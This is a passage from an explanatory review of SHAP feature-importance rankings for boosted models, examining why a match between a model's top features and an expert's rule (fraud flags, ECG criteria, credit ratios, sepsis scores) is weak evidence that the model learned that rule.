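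In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how well the rankings discover the genes behind a drug response. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list than the interventional ranking, because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. The interventional ranking improved when they used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Changing the model can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the value function.

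Interventional SHAP is the better choice for checking whether a classifier contains an expert's rule, because that is a question about the model. Conditional SHAP could rank account age near the top because the model uses the number of past payments, which is related to account age. An analyst would then report a matching feature that the model might never use.

### Copies that the model does use

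Interventional SHAP gives no credit to a copy of a feature that the model doesn't use, but if the model uses both copies, any of these methods will divide the credit between them. Suppose half the trees in a model split on the payment amount in dollars and the other half on the same amount in euros. If a single amount column would have had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5, each of the two may have only 0.25. A feature with a value of 0.3 would then rank above both, although payment size still matters most.

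Under the conditional approach, adding a copy of a feature can change the ranking even if the model never uses the copy. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) consider a model that adds two independent features and doesn't use a copy of the second. The two features are equally important when the copy is left out of the calculation, but when it is included, the second feature shares its credit with the copy and falls below the first, although the model is effectively the same. They propose giving one joint value to a group of features that interact in the model or the data. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) reports a similar effect in breast-cancer gene data, where duplicating the top-ranked gene drastically changed a Shapley-based ranking.

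Near-copies of features are common because analysts often build one feature from another. Ombiro and Shibwabo (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems*, trained seven kinds of classifier to detect shade on solar panels. The inputs included the panel-side voltage and the difference between the grid voltage and the panel voltage. Because the grid stays near 233 volts, these two inputs contain almost the same information. The panel voltage ranked first for XGBoost, while for a nearest-neighbour classifier the difference ranked first and the panel voltage third. Comparing only the names of the top features would therefore overstate how much the two models disagree.

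A simple precaution is to add the SHAP values of near-duplicate features for each case before taking absolute values and averaging. The sum gives the credit for the information those features share, which is usually what an expert's rule refers to.

### The background sample and the output scale

Under interventional SHAP, a different background sample can change which feature comes first. Suppose the payment rule flags a large payment from a new account, and the background sample contains payments by established business customers, all from old accounts and 90% of them large. Compared with the large payments, the flagged payment differs only in account age, so age gets the full credit of 1. Compared with the small ones, it differs in both features, and each gets 1/2. The averages are 0.95 for account age and 0.05 for amount.

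If the background instead consists of new customers, and 90% of their payments are small, the amount gets all the credit against the small payments and none against the large ones, where there is no difference to explain. Its average credit is therefore 0.9, and account age gets 0. Both explanations are correct. The first shows why the bank flagged this payment rather than a typical business payment, and the second shows why it flagged this one rather than another new customer's.

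Sundararajan and Najmi favour a single reference case chosen by the analyst, which at least makes the comparison explicit. The choice can go unnoticed when the background is a larger sample. For example, if an analyst takes the first rows of a file sorted by date or customer type, those rows may resemble one of the two backgrounds above.

Whether SHAP values are computed in log-odds or probability can also change the order of the features. Going from −8 to −5 in log-odds raises the probability of fraud from about 0.03% to 0.7%, while going from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it from 38% to 62%. The first step is three times as large in log-odds, but the second is far more likely to affect a decision. A feature that mainly separates very safe payments from fairly safe ones can therefore rank first by log-odds but much lower by probability. An expert's rule is usually about which cases to flag, so it may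 match the probability ranking better.

The scale also affects comparisons between models. In the solar-panel study, the SHAP software returned values in log-odds for XGBoost and logistic regression but in probabilities for the other five classifiers. Ombiro and Shibwabo therefore converted each feature's mean absolute SHAP value into a share of its model's total. This makes the sizes comparable across models, but it doesn't remove the scale's effect on the order of the features.

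### Different training runs

Even with every setting fixed, training the model on a different sample can change the ranking. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost to tell two types of leukaemia apart, using measurements from 7,129 gene probes in 72 patients. They split the patients into training and test sets in three different ways. All three models classified every test patient correctly, but their top three genes differed. Many genes evidently carry enough information to distinguish the two types, so a match with a gene that experts favour could depend on the split.

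They also simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which differed systematically between the two classes. One SHAP calculation on a single XGBoost model ranked five of these ten features in the top 12. It assigned zero importance to four others, including the one with the strongest signal, which ranked 669th.

Their remedy is to draw many random samples from the data with replacement, retrain the model on each and combine the results. A feature's RoSHAP score is (1 − P₀) × m²/s, where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature gets no credit, m is the median of its total absolute SHAP value in the other runs, and s is the standard deviation of that total over the runs. A feature scores well if it gets credit often, in large amounts and consistently. With 1,000 runs, eight of the ten signals were in the top 12, and the lowest ranked 85th. With ten runs, eight were again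 in the top 12, but the lowest ranked 317th.

The single run may overstate the danger. The strongest signal got some credit in all 1,000 retrained models, so a run that gave it none must have been very unusual. The other results are still a good reason to distrust a single ranking from a small dataset with many features.

Rankings can be much steadier when there are few features and many cases. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost to predict whether students would answer exercises correctly on ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform. They used 13 features, such as problem difficulty and the student's past accuracy. One dataset had about 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students, and the other had 241,212 from 2,062. For each dataset, they trained 15 models on random selections of students, reusing some selections.

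Spearman's correlation between two rankings is 1 if they have the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across selections of students, the average correlation was between 0.992 and 1.000. Path-dependent and interventional SHAP also gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.989 on the larger dataset and 0.996 on the smaller one, even though many of the features overlapped. In the larger dataset, for example, a student's position in the sequence of exercises had a correlation of 0.92 with the session number.

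Some neighbouring features still changed places. In the smaller dataset, path-dependent SHAP ranked past accuracy on the same skill second (0.360) and response time third (0.291). Interventional SHAP put response time second (0.308) and past accuracy third (0.304), so the top three features were the same under both methods, but their order was not. The 15 models also shared many of their students, which makes agreement between them more likely than it would be with new data from another platform.

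Padi and colleagues checked whether the features SHAP ranked highly were useful by retraining the model without them. On the larger dataset, removing the top five lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.647, compared with 0.750 after removing five at random. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.) Rankings by gain and by permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values to see how much worse the model does, performed about as well. The test therefore supports the SHAP ranking but doesn't show that it is better than the other two.

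Training the model repeatedly cannot reveal an error that affects every run. The original version of the smaller dataset listed each exercise once for every skill it involved, with the same answer each time. A feature that summarised the student's last ten answers could therefore include the answer the model was supposed to predict. In an early analysis, a group of features including this one dominated the ranking. After Padi and colleagues removed the duplicates, problem difficulty ranked first, as it did in the larger dataset.

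### Credit for features that could not change the prediction

A more basic criticism is that SHAP can rank features wrongly even when the model, the data and the calculation are all correct. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, base this on a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

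One of their examples is a tree with two yes-or-no features. If the first feature is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when the second is 0. For a case in which both are 1, the first feature guarantees the output by itself, so the second is irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Knowing the first feature alone gives an expected output of 1, and knowing the second alone gives 5/4. The SHAP values are:

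- **First feature:** ½ × [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 5/4)] = 0
- **Second feature:** ½ × [(5/4 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4

SHAP can assign zero importance to the feature that determines a prediction and all the importance to an irrelevant one. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases for classifiers and for models whose output changes smoothly. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rely on SHAP.

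The payment rule has a milder version of the problem. The rule never flags a payment from an old account, so the amount is irrelevant there, even when it is large. In the earlier calculation with independent features, SHAP still gave the amount 1/8. The order was right, since account age got −3/8. Campbell and colleagues similarly object that, in trees, SHAP can credit a feature that appears only on branches the case never reaches. They trained XGBoost on survey data to predict ten-year survival, and for one of the patients they examined, TreeSHAP and Eject gave the largest value to different features.

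Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function with one where v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. The first feature in their example gets 1 and the second gets 0. For the payment that meets both conditions, amount and account age get 1/2 each, because only the two together guarantee a flag. Checking a guarantee over every possible input takes too long for a complex model, so their tool, nuSHAP, checks it only on a sample of inputs.

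One study compared nuSHAP with the SHAP package using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. It covered the top five features and gave most weight to the top three. For XGBoost, with 50 cases from each of three datasets, the average overlap was 0.12, 0.05 and 0.17 when the study ranked SHAP values with their signs, and 0.17, 0.08 and 0.43 when it ignored the signs. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) found similarly low averages, between 0.10 and 0.15, on two other datasets. Its logic-based scores agreed with each other much more closely, even when they used different formulas, which suggests that the value function causes most of the disagreement.

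Létoffé and colleagues' claim that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools is too strong for their results as a whole, since the average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the small iris flower dataset. For XGBoost, they used SHAP's general-purpose explainers rather than TreeSHAP, so some of the disagreement may come from sampling error.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the two scores measure different things. SHAP measures how much a feature changes the expected output when other features may be unknown. In the two-feature example, learning that the second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. The first feature scores zero because a rise of 1/4 and a fall of 1/4 cancel. Over all four combinations, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.25 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. That order is reasonable, because the second feature changes the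 output by 2 whenever the first is 0, while the first never changes it by more than 1.5.

The logical definition also has weaknesses. A guarantee over all possible inputs covers combinations of feature values that never occur, and critics raise the same objection to interventional SHAP. A guarantee over only a sample may fail on the next case. Relevance is also all-or-nothing, so a feature counts as relevant even if it could reverse the prediction only in very rare circumstances.

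An expert's rule guarantees that a payment is flagged if conditions A and B hold. nuSHAP is therefore more relevant than SHAP for checking whether a model follows such a rule in a particular case. The choice between them may matter less for the list of top features. If the four kinds of payment are equally common, both methods rank amount and account age joint first for the payment rule.

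## What does a match in top features show, and what does it leave open?

Suppose an analyst makes all these choices carefully, retrains the model several times, and finds amount and account age, the same features the payment rule uses, at the top of every list. To conclude that the model has learned the rule, the analyst must also assume that a model with these top features would be unlikely to combine them differently. That assumption fails even with only two features.

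### Four models, one ranking

In the simple case from earlier, half of all payments are large (A), half come from new accounts (B), and the two conditions are independent. Four different models could use these conditions. The first flags a payment if both A and B hold, the second if at least one holds, and the third if exactly one holds. The fourth outputs the average of A and B as a score, which is 1 if both hold, 1/2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A bank would notice at once whether it had the "and" model or the "or" model, because the first flags a quarter of its payments and the second flags three quarters.

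The SHAP values of the amount are:

| Model | Large, new account | Large, old account | Small, new account | Small, old account | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/8 | 1/8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | 1/4 |
| A or B | 1/8 | 3/8 | −1/8 | −3/8 | 1/4 |
| Exactly one of A and B | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average of A and B | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The values for account age are the same, but with the columns for the two mixed kinds of payment swapped, so their mean is also 1/4 in every model. Two conditions allow 16 yes-or-no rules. Ten of these depend on both conditions, and all ten give each feature a mean of 1/4, including rules that no investigator would write, such as flagging every payment except large ones from new accounts.

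A beeswarm plot distinguishes some of these models, but not "and" from "or". In both, the dots for large payments are split equally between 1/8 and 3/8, and the dots for small payments between −1/8 and −3/8. The models differ in which payments get which values. A payment with a SHAP value of 3/8 for its amount also has 3/8 for its account age under "and", but −1/8 under "or". The plot doesn't show this difference because it gives each feature its own row and doesn't connect the dots that belong to one payment.

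The exact tie depends on the even split. If 10% of payments are large and 20% come from new accounts, amount ranks slightly ahead of account age under the "and" rule (0.036 to 0.032), while account age ranks well ahead under the "or" rule (0.288 to 0.144). Both features still come out on top under either rule, which is all a feature match requires.

The four models differ in the joint term, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none), computed for a payment that meets both conditions. This term measures how much the two conditions together add beyond the sum of what each adds alone.

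| Model | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/4 |
| A or B | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/4 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Average of A and B | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |

(The SHAP interaction value is half of this.)

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general formula behind this. A feature's SHAP value is its main effect, plus half of each joint term with one other feature, plus a third of each joint term with two others, and so on. For the payment that meets both conditions, the main effect of the amount is 1/4 under both "and" (1/2 − 1/4) and "or" (1 − 3/4). Half the joint term then raises the SHAP value to 3/8 under "and" and lowers it to 1/8 under "or". Under "exactly one", the main effect is zero and the whole SHAP value comes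 from the joint term. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual SHAP values do not show whether a model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions. A feature can even have a SHAP value of zero for a case because several of its interactions cancel.

In practice, the serious confusion is between "and" and "or". A boosted model has trouble learning "exactly one" from evenly split data, since neither condition reduces the error by itself. The fourth model, the average, becomes a yes-or-no rule once somebody applies a cut-off. It makes the same decisions as "A and B" if the bank flags scores above 3/4, and the same decisions as "A or B" if the bank flags scores above 1/4. SHAP values for a boosted classifier usually describe the log-odds before any cut-off, so they also leave open which rule the decisions follow.

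### Thresholds and direction

Two models can also both flag large payments from new accounts but use different age limits. Suppose that 10% of payments are large, 20% come from accounts less than 30 days old and 35% from accounts less than 60 days old, with age and amount independent. The heuristic, with its 30-day limit, flags 2% of payments. A model with a 60-day limit flags 3.5%, which gives investigators 75% more payments to review. Yet amount ranks ahead of account age in both, with mean absolute SHAP values of 0.036 and 0.032 for the heuristic and about 0.063 and 0.046 for the model.

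The ranking also leaves out the signs of the SHAP values, so a model that flags small payments from new accounts could have the same top features. A beeswarm plot shows the signs, but they are easy to misread. A SHAP value compares a payment with the average payment, whereas people often want to know what would happen if this payment were a little larger. For example, a model might score amounts up to $1,000 at 0, amounts from there to $5,000 at 1, and larger amounts at 0.6. A payment of $4,900 would get a positive SHAP value for its amount, but adding $200 would lower the score.

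*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any SHAP value there are models that share it and behave in opposite ways near the case in question. Someone who sees only the SHAP value can therefore do no better than guess whether raising the feature would raise the output. In the paper's experiments, which trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, SHAP came close to random guessing at this task. The paper did not test boosted trees, and its theorem assumes functions made of sloping line segments, while a tree's output moves in steps. The result gives more reason to distrust the sign of a single SHAP value than to distrust a dependence plot, where a threshold shows up across many cases.

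Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows a model's prediction for a case. They call the explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone. Their measure of complexity, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. By this definition, SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees in general, but they are for trees of small depth. Boosting uses shallow trees, but it adds up hundreds of them, and the sum is equivalent to a single tree that may be very deep, so the result for shallow trees doesn't obviously carry over.

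SHAP values still carry information about the model's logic. For each payment, the baseline and the SHAP values add up to the model's output, so the complete set of values for all payments distinguishes all four models above. Averaging the values into a list of top features loses this information.

### Agreement by chance is the wrong comparison

One could reply that a close match would be too much of a coincidence if the model had not learned the experts' logic. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue this explicitly in *Clinical and radiographic factors associated with surgical approach selection*. They trained XGBoost on 98 hip replacements to predict whether the surgeon had reached the joint from the front or from the back and side. The SHAP ranking agreed with surgical reasoning. They call this agreement "not coincidental" and take it as a sign that the model's decision boundaries are clinically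 plausible.

Suppose a heuristic uses 4 of the 20 available features, and at least three of them appear in the model's top five. There are 15,504 possible sets of five features, of which 480 contain exactly three of the heuristic's features (four ways to choose the three, times 120 ways to choose the other two from the remaining 16) and 16 contain all four. If every set were equally likely, the probability of such a match by chance would be 496/15,504, or about 0.032.

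That would be significant at the usual 0.05 level, but it only rejects the hypothesis that the model's features were chosen at random, which nobody believed. Experts put a feature into a rule because it has predicted the outcome in their experience, and a boosted model splits on a feature because the split reduces error in the training data. Both processes favor predictive features, so they will tend to select the same ones even if they combine them in quite different ways.

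A fairer comparison includes only the features that have some predictive value. If only eight of the 20 are predictive, and both the expert and the model choose from those eight, the probability of the same match is 28/56, or one half. If only six are predictive, the match is certain, because a list of five can leave out only one of the six.

The hip study fits this description. Its two groups of patients differed clearly in several of the features that later ranked high. Patients operated on from the front were 68.6 years old on average and the others 58.0, and the angle and offset of the thigh bone also differed. Any good model would have used these features. So Li and colleagues are probably right that the agreement is no coincidence, but it could arise without shared decision boundaries.

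The model's leading features match the experts' list, but the direction of one of them may well be the reverse of what the experts' reasoning implies. Osteoporosis was among the leading features, and in these patients it was strongly associated with the operation from the front (odds ratio 19.7). Yet according to the paper's discussion, surgeons tend to prefer the other route when the bone is weak. The paper's description of the SHAP plot gives the direction for the other four leading features but not for osteoporosis.

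### How much a match should change the estimate

Bayes' theorem makes the question exact. What counts is how much more likely a match is when the model has learned the rule than when it has not. The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance beforehand that the model has learned the rule. If it has, the probability of a feature match is 0.95. If it has not, the probability is still 0.80, for the reasons just given. After a match, the probability that the model has learned the rule is

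(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285/0.845,

or about 34%. The match has added four percentage points.

Nearly everything depends on the figure of 0.80:

| Probability of a match if the model has not learned the rule | Probability that it has, after a match |
|---|---|
| 0.032 (features drawn at random from 20) | 93% |
| 0.50 (features drawn from eight predictive ones) | 45% |
| 0.80 | 34% |
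| 0.95 | 30% |

An analyst who uses the first row will think the question almost settled. One who uses the third row would need 18 independent matches to raise the probability from 30% to 90%. Published matches are seldom independent, because researchers working on the same problem tend to use the same few datasets and well-known predictors.

Loose matching raises the figure further. Zhou and colleagues wrote that their ranking validated the Sokolow–Lyon voltage rule for a thickened heart muscle. They had three rankings, one for each set of ECG measurements. In two of them, the top feature was a measurement of the T wave (the wave that follows the main heartbeat on the trace) in lead V6, which they connected with the "strain pattern", another recognised sign of the condition. In the third, the T wave in lead aVR came first. Zhou and colleagues noted that cardiologists often overlook that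 lead, but suggested that it mirrors the changes on the other side of the heart. So voltages count as a match, as do T waves in the expected leads, and a T wave in an unexpected lead counts if it can be explained. It is hard to think of a ranking that would have failed. A match would have been stronger evidence if they had named one rule and one standard of agreement beforehand.

The figure of 0.95 may be too high as well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a case with two correlated features, income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrainings that differed only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half. The paper proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of a single model's features can be faithful to that model, stable across retrainings, and complete all at once. Averaging over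 many models makes the ranking stable but leaves such features tied. An expert's rule that uses income may therefore match one training run and not the next, so a match and a mismatch are both weaker evidence about whether the model learned the rule.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Matches persuade people because they make an explanation plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines **plausibility** as how convincing an explanation is to people, and **faithfulness** as how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge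 has no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend keeping human judgement out of any test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. They can judge its plausibility, which is how closely it resembles what they would have expected. Jacovi and Goldberg list a 2017 paper on SHAP by Lundberg and Lee among the works that conflate faithfulness with plausibility.

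A feature match measures plausibility, or how well the explanation agrees with the expert's knowledge. The model affects the result only through the explanation. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that grading explanations this way does no harm when the model works as experts expect, because a faithful explanation then scores well. But if the model works in some strange way, a faithful explanation looks strange and scores badly, and an unfaithful one may score better.

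They demonstrate this with a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits, whose weights show each pixel's true contribution. They gave a pixel in the top left corner a large weight, equal for all ten digits, which raised every digit's score by the same amount and so changed no decision. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of images whose top-contributing pixel lay within the area of the digit fell from 100% to 0%. Their attribution was weight times pixel value, which can credit a pixel that never varies. SHAP would not credit such a pixel, so this change would not work against it, but the example still shows that agreement with human expectations can change completely while the decisions stay the same.

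TreeSHAP's arithmetic is rarely the problem, and a ranking can be a faithful summary of average contributions, but readers go wrong when they take it as a summary of the model's logic. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe how people supply reasoning that the explanation does not contain. They studied language models that first select some words of a text and then classify the text from those words alone. They trained another classifier on only the positions of the selected words, and it could predict the model's decision 41.4% of the time on a four-way news task where guessing gives 25%. This doesn't prove that the model used the positions, but it leaves that possibility open, even though a reader would naturally assume that the words' meaning decided the classification. A correct list of inputs can therefore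 be compatible with a mechanism nobody had in mind. A cardiologist who sees two voltages near the top of a SHAP ranking will likewise think of adding them up, as cardiologists do.

People also tend to stop looking once they have an explanation that makes sense. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws this from research on how people make sense of events. In its example, a heat map on a chest X-ray marks areas inside the lungs. That looks like a good reason to predict COVID-19, so a radiologist may not ask whether the model is relying on a spurious pattern. Researchers seem to have the same habit, since the systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports that showing a few reasonable-looking examples is a common way to evaluate an explanation method.

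### What a match does establish

A match still provides some evidence about what the model uses. Interventional SHAP gives zero to any feature that the model doesn't use, so a high value for amount proves that the output depends on the amount for at least some payments. If amount and account age lead the list, no other single feature moves the output more on average. That rules out some gross errors, such as a model that relies mainly on the customer's reference number or on a column filled in after the fraud was discovered.

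Even this protection is incomplete, because an expected feature can contain an error as easily as an unexpected one. In Padi and colleagues' tutoring data, the feature that leaked the answer was a summary of the student's recent answers, which any teacher would expect to rank near the top.

A high rank also does not guarantee that a feature mattered to a given decision, in the logical sense of relevance discussed earlier. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examined all yes-or-no functions of four features and found that in 61.75% of them an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. These rankings are for single predictions, and averaging over many cases may remove some of the reversals.

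A mismatch is often more useful than a match. In the illustrative figures above, the top features fail to match for 5% of models that have learned the rule and 20% of models that haven't. A mismatch therefore lowers the probability that the model has learned the rule from 30% to about 10%, while a match raises it by only four points. A mismatch can mislead if the rule concerns rare events or if SHAP has assigned a feature's credit to a near-copy, but it gives the analyst something to investigate. Wang and Wang go further, saying that the purpose of explanations is to find mismatches between a model and prior knowledge.

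Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give an example of such an investigation in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a tutorial in the SHAP documentation. They simulate a company that uses an XGBoost model to predict which customers will renew a subscription. According to the SHAP values, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, the opposite of what one would expect. In this scenario, the analysts check the code for errors and then ask colleagues on the business side, who explain that the people who report bugs are heavy users who value the product. The analysts would not have looked into this if the SHAP values had matched their expectations.

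### Additive models

SHAP does recover what each feature does in one kind of model, the generalised additive model, which is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, with no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP returns each of these functions exactly, apart from a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. In the average of A and B, for example, the SHAP value of the amount is 1/4 for every large payment and −1/4 for every small one, whatever the age of the account. They also checked the result on a model of travel data, using a standard SHAP program that only approximates the Shapley formula. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's true curve.

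A boosted classifier is additive in log-odds if every tree splits only once. For such a model, a plot of SHAP values against the amount would show the real threshold, the direction and the size of the step. If the expert's heuristic awards points for each condition, it is also additive, and the two could be compared directly. With trees of depth two, the model can contain interactions between pairs of features but nothing more complicated, and SHAP interaction values recover those as well. Trees of depth six, like those in the heart-muscle classifier, can contain interactions among up to six features. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the interactions in several trained models and found that boosted trees lay between a purely additive model and one made entirely of interactions.

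In a blog post about von Luxburg's talk on these results, Jessica Hullman points out the irony that the guarantee covers the models that least need explaining. Nobody needs SHAP for an additive model, because its curves can be drawn directly. That is a fair point, but analysts often don't know how close a boosted model is to being additive. If its interaction values are small throughout, the plots of single features can be taken nearly at face value, though the guarantee still doesn't cover the ranking of features.

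### Whether the heuristic is right

When the features match, some authors treat the model as evidence for the rule, as Zhou and colleagues do with the voltage criteria. A match suggests that the rule's features help predict the label in that dataset, but it doesn't show that they cause the outcome or that acting on them would change it.

Because Dillon and colleagues wrote their simulation, they know the true effect of every feature. The three highest-ranked features are the discount offered, the money spent on advertising to the customer, and the number of bugs reported. Advertising has no effect on renewal. It ranks high because the company spends more on customers who use the product often or have recently upgraded, and those customers renew anyway. XGBoost favours simple models, so it tends to use one feature that summarises several causes instead of the causes themselves. Discounts slightly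 raise the chance of renewal, but the model associates them with customers who leave, since the sales staff offer the largest discounts to people who seem uninterested. Of the effects they discuss, the model gets the effect of the regional economy about right, because that feature is independent of the others.

A sales manager at this company might have a rule of thumb that customers who see a lot of advertising will renew. The model's ranking would match the rule, but both would rely on the same correlation, and neither would be evidence that more advertising keeps customers. The bug-report result looks odd enough to make someone check it, but the advertising result looks sensible, and Dillon and colleagues warn that a company could discover the mistake only after spending money on advertising.

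Some medical papers now caution against reading SHAP values as causal. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, describes mean absolute SHAP values as average magnitudes of contribution, not probabilities, odds ratios or causal effects. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, a review of cancer prediction, warns against treating SHAP's popularity as evidence of causal validity.

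Testing whether a heuristic is causally right takes a different kind of analysis. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which removes the parts of advertising and renewals that the confounding features can predict, then tests whether the remainders are related. In the simulated company, they found no evidence that advertising affected renewals (p = 0.85). The method works for advertising because the company has recorded everything that influences how it advertises. It can't isolate the effect of discounts, because they depend on how much the customer needs the product, which the company never measured.

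## What has been found when SHAP rankings are compared with experts' own rules?

Only a few studies compare a SHAP ranking with something more definite than general expert knowledge, such as expert-assigned weights, a published risk score, or a rule that a computer can run. Four useful comparisons concern company defaults (2021), sepsis (2021), computer algebra (2023) and gravitational waves (2026). In each, the training labels recorded facts, such as a default or a death, rather than the rule's output, so the labels did not guarantee a match.

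### Credit analysts and company defaults

In *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021) trained XGBoost to predict which companies would go out of business within a year. The data, mostly on French companies, came from Tinubu Square, a firm that assesses companies' credit risk. Four of the firm's analysts each independently divided 100 points among the model's features according to how much each feature matters in rating a company. The features include several financial ratios of each type, distinguished by number (R1, R2, R3).

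| Feature | Total points (of 400) | Lowest and highest from one analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity R2 | 90 | 20–30 |
| Solvency R1 | 80 | 10–25 |
| Solvency R2 | 55 | 5–25 |
| Profitability R2 | 55 | 5–30 |
| Liquidity R1 | 45 | 5–15 |
| Change in sales | 19 | 1–10 |
| Country | 19 | 2–10 |
| Time in business | 17 | 2–5 |
| Profitability R1 | 15 | 0–5 |
| Profitability R3 | 5 | 0–5 |

(The four published scores for liquidity R2 add up to 100, but the printed total of 90 is probably right, because it brings all the points to 400.)

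Profitability R3, the feature at the bottom of this table, ranked first for the model by mean absolute SHAP. It measures how effectively a company uses its assets to generate earnings. Three analysts gave it no points and the fourth gave it 5. Time in business and country also ranked high for the model and low for the analysts. Solvency R1, a measure of whether a company can meet its short-term debts, was the only feature that ranked high for both. El-Qadi and colleagues conclude that the analysts look mainly at a company's short-term position, while the model relies mainly on its long-term position.

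The model predicted fewer defaults for companies in Great Britain, although nobody had programmed it to. This matches Tinubu's own rating formula, the Scorecard, which gives British companies a better grade than companies elsewhere with similar ratios. Yet the analysts gave country only 19 of their 400 points, so the weights they reported may not fully describe how the firm rates companies.

The mismatch at the top of the list is fairly good evidence that the model does not weigh the ratios as the analysts do, but some of it may come from how the study counts features. The analysts gave the three profitability ratios 75 points together, compared with 135 each for liquidity and solvency, so they did consider profitability but preferred a different measure of it. If the three ratios overlap, the model could have split on any of them, and comparing whole groups would have been fairer. The analysts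 also usually see only companies that ask for a large amount of credit, while the model learned from all kinds of companies.

A bigger problem is that the model predicted defaults poorly. On data from 2013 to 2018, it had an AUC of 0.747 and caught 15% of the defaults, and only about 1% of the companies it flagged later defaulted. Defaults are so rare that XGBoost predicted none when trained on the original data. El-Qadi and colleagues therefore added artificial defaults, made by interpolating between real ones, until there was one default for every two surviving companies. The SHAP values explain a model trained on this altered data, and a better model might rank the features differently.

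El-Qadi and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with the Scorecard's grades, which run from A (little or no risk) to F. They averaged the model's predicted probabilities for the companies in each grade, then gave every company the grade whose average was closest to its own prediction. This gave an F to many companies that the Scorecard had placed in the middle grades. They see this as welcome caution, but the conversion may partly explain it, since the grade averages were close together and every probability above 0.285 became an F. The study reports how well the models predicted defaults but not how well the Scorecard or the analysts did, so it doesn't show whether the model was right to differ.

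The analysts also disagreed with one another. One gave 30 points to profitability R2 and another gave it 5, so the combined ranking is an average that may not match any analyst's own view. Doctors can disagree even more. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine-Learning Model for Predicting Suboptimal Clinical Response After Sleeve Gastrectomy* (2026) compared XGBoost with ten doctors at predicting which patients would respond poorly to weight-loss surgery. Agreement among the doctors was below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the junior doctors had an average AUC of 0.481, no better than guessing. When experts differ this much, there is no single expert rule for a model to match.

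### Risk scores for sepsis

Published risk scores avoid this difficulty, because everyone who applies a score to the same patient should get the same result. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,344 emergency patients in Maastricht with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, 174 of whom died within 31 days. The researchers trained XGBoost on 1,244 of the patients and used the other 100 to compare it with four doctors and three risk scores, SOFA, abbMEDS and mREMS, which add up points for signs of severe illness.

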